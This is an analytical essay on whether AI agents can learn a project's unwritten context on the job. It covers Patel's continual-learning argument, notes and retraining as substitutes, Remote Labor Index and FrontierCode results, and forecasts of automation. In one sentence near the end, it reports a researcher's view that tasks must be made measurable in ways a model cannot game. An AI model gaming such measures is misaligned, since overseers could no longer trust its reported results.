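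If this position is right, an agent will do about as well on its hundredth task in a project as on its first, while an engineer improves, and each new model will be better at separate tasks without coming closer to matching a colleague who has worked on the project for a year. On SlopCodeBench, GPT-6 Astra completed only three more of the 196 checkpoints than GPT-5.5, as Patel would expect.

The agents in FeatureLoop and the takeover study often failed even when they had the full history, so memory is not the only thing they lack. Patel's account also fits software less well than editing because a programmer's work is already text, as the essay acknowledges.

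#### Would notes be enough?

Notes can fully capture some kinds of project knowledge. "The bank ignores reference numbers" fits in one line, and an agent that reads it knows as much about that point as the engineer who wrote it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, agrees that losing the reason for an optimisation is a problem but thinks it has obvious fixes. For instance, a comment next to the optimised lines would survive every compaction of the agent's context because it is in the file.

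Taste and judgement are more like playing the saxophone, which is hard to learn from written instructions. Epoch AI gave Fable 5.1 many examples of its charts, and the model still produced a cluttered one. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (2026), Patel imagines an endless line of saxophone students, each of whom reads all the earlier students' notes and adds to them. Patel doubts that any text would let the next student play well at the first attempt.

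Companies have three main ways to stand in for an engineer's accumulated understanding:

| Substitute | What it can carry | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Records, such as comments, reviews and context files | Facts and reasons that somebody stated | The agent has to find them, and they go out of date |
| Memory, meaning notes that an agent writes for later sessions | What earlier sessions discovered | It holds only what seemed worth noting at the time |
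| Retraining a model on the company's own work | Habits and preferences that many examples show but nobody stated | It is expensive, and a fact that changes is hard to correct |

In tests, notes from earlier tasks helped when researchers picked the right one, but not when the agent had to find it itself.

Several companies are working on models that keep learning. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and Khurram Javed have founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously from experience. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, they argue that the world is far more complex than any agent, so an agent must keep updating its picture of it. The usual obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old abilities as it learns new ones, but Sutton calls it "totally curable". In Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*,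 Jessy Lin of the start-up Engram says that today's models are limited by their understanding of new and changing contexts, not by raw intelligence, and that they should absorb these contexts into their weights. Both companies need investors to believe that the problem is important and solvable. They agree with Patel about what the problem is but are more confident that it can be solved.

Even a working method of storing a company's knowledge in a model's weights might not suit every company. A server is efficient when many conversations share one set of weights at the same time. Patel estimates the ideal number for DeepSeek V3, a large model, at more than 2,400. If each company needed its own full set of weights, a large organisation with thousands of busy agents could fill such a server, but a single user could pay more than a hundred times as much for the same computing. Smaller add-ons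 to a shared model would avoid much of this cost, if they can hold enough of the company's knowledge.

Retraining also reaches only what somebody recorded, which leaves out the 200,000-euro limit.

### The case that the gap is passing

People who expect the gap to close mainly point to how quickly models have improved. METR says its finding about rejected patches doesn't show a fundamental limit. Lambert expects more context and more computing power to be enough. According to Transformer, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agrees with Patel about continual learning, while Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, disagrees.

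*The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (Patel, Dwarkesh Podcast, June 2026) describes a stronger version of the optimists' view to argue against it. AI companies are betting that if they train models on millions of tasks with checkable results, the models will develop general skills, such as making progress for weeks on an open-ended job despite errors and ambiguity. Those skills would make up for the inability to learn on the job. If so, newer models will need less help with unfamiliar projects even if their weights never change in use. A commenter on the Dwarkesh Podcast site suggested testing whether models trained on more kinds of task pick up a new one faster, with no further training.

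#### The Remote Labor Index

The most striking recent rise is on the Remote Labor Index, a set of 240 real freelance projects such as animations, floor plans, product designs and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, gave agents the client's brief and files. Three human evaluators then compared each result with the professional's work and voted on whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version as equally good.

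| Agent or model | Projects completed to a professional standard |
|---|---|
| Manus, best in October 2025 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 41.3% |

In 13 months, the best result rose from 6 projects to about 99, doubling roughly every three months. That pace can't last, because fewer than two more doublings would take the score past 100%.

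Better harnesses account for some of the rise. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 ran in stronger setups than before, with up to 24 hours per project and more than 30 professional applications. The Center also added a critic agent that reviewed each result like a demanding client and sent it back for revision. But the three models' setups were similar, and Fable 5 still did about twice as well as Opus 4.8, although with a larger budget per project. The Center kept human evaluators because an automated judge it tried scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9%, nearly three times the human evaluators' score.

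#### Do freelance briefs involve project context?

The index provides very little evidence about missing project context because its design removes the problem. The professional who did each job also supplied the brief and files, which ensured they contained enough information, and the researchers asked for any missing material. They left out projects that require talking to the client or working in a team. They also left out back-end development, the kind of work the payments job involves, because they couldn't easily evaluate it on their platform.

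The failures in 2025 therefore did not come from missing information. Evaluators found poor quality in 45.6% of the results, incomplete work in 35.7% and corrupted files in 17.6%, and some results had more than one of these problems. An agent that starts delivering the eight-minute video a client asked for, instead of an eight-second one, has become more competent but no better at discovering a bank's habits.

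The index is evidence against the argument that tacit knowledge is out of a model's reach. Mazeika and colleagues first tried scoring the projects with detailed checklists, but a design could meet every point and still fall short of professional standards. The evaluators therefore judged the work as a whole. Models now meet those standards much more often, even though the briefs didn't spell them out. But a model's training data contains many examples of good professional work and few, if any, of how one company handles its payments.

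Comparing the index with FrontierCode supports this reading. Claude Opus 5.5 had the best score in Anthropic's comparison on both before Fable 5.2 arrived:

| Benchmark | What the agent has to work out | Opus 5.5 | Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | How to deliver professional work from a complete brief | 21.3% | 41.3% |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | What a project's maintainers would want | 45.5% | 49.1% |

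The score nearly doubled on the benchmark with complete briefs but rose by less than four points on the one where the agent had to infer a maintainer's wishes. This comparison covers only one pair of models on two benchmarks with different scales, so it can't establish a pattern. Fable 5.2 also gained almost 17 points over Fable 5.1 on FrontierCode, and Anthropic, which sells the model, says it has "strong architectural judgment". On these figures, though, coding skill is improving faster than the ability to fit into someone else's project. The steep rise on SWE-Bench Pro is less reliable evidence of the trend because many of its tasks were broken.

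#### Statements from late 2026

Patel now holds parts of both positions. In June 2025, Patel gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as a person by 2032. By 13 November 2026, Patel expected superintelligence by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027 (*The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*). Part of the evidence comes from METR, which spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that the company's progress on well-scoped tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic also reported that Claude "leads" more than 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February.

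Eleven days later, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel repeated that models' inability to learn does limit what they can do at work. A system like GPT-6 can solve famous mathematical problems, Patel said, "but it can't be my video editor". The two statements are compatible because Patel expects AI to automate AI research first, and expects the automated researchers to produce models that can learn like people. On this account, current models won't close the gap, but it may not last long.

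Other forecasts are further apart on the dates. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted by Willison in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, said in October 2025 that agents couldn't yet work like an employee or an intern, and that getting there would probably take a decade. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, published on Patel's site on 27 November 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, while Ege Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. None of these forecasts is specifically about project context, but full automation of work would have to include learning how an unfamiliar company operates, so each date is also a guess at the latest date by which this gap will close.

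Much of the recent progress has been on tasks whose results a computer can easily check. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecast that by the end of 2026, AI would complete half of software tasks that take people years or even decades, if the results were easy to verify and the work needed few new ideas. For a 90% success rate, the forecast drops to tasks that take people hours or days. The payments job takes a person a few hours, but it isn't easy to verify, because no test in the repository includes the bank.

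This is also the main objection to Patel's newer argument. The researcher Cindy Wu replied that most of the difficulty lies in turning a vague goal into something measurable that a model can't game. Patel answers that general methods spread beyond the tasks they were developed for. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to improve translation, but it also works for text and images of all kinds. Whether a method for learning on the job would spread in the same way depends on how much it can learn from weak signals. A payments company has no score for how well a change fits its design, just a reviewer who says, perhaps once in three years, that the team tried this before and it went wrong.
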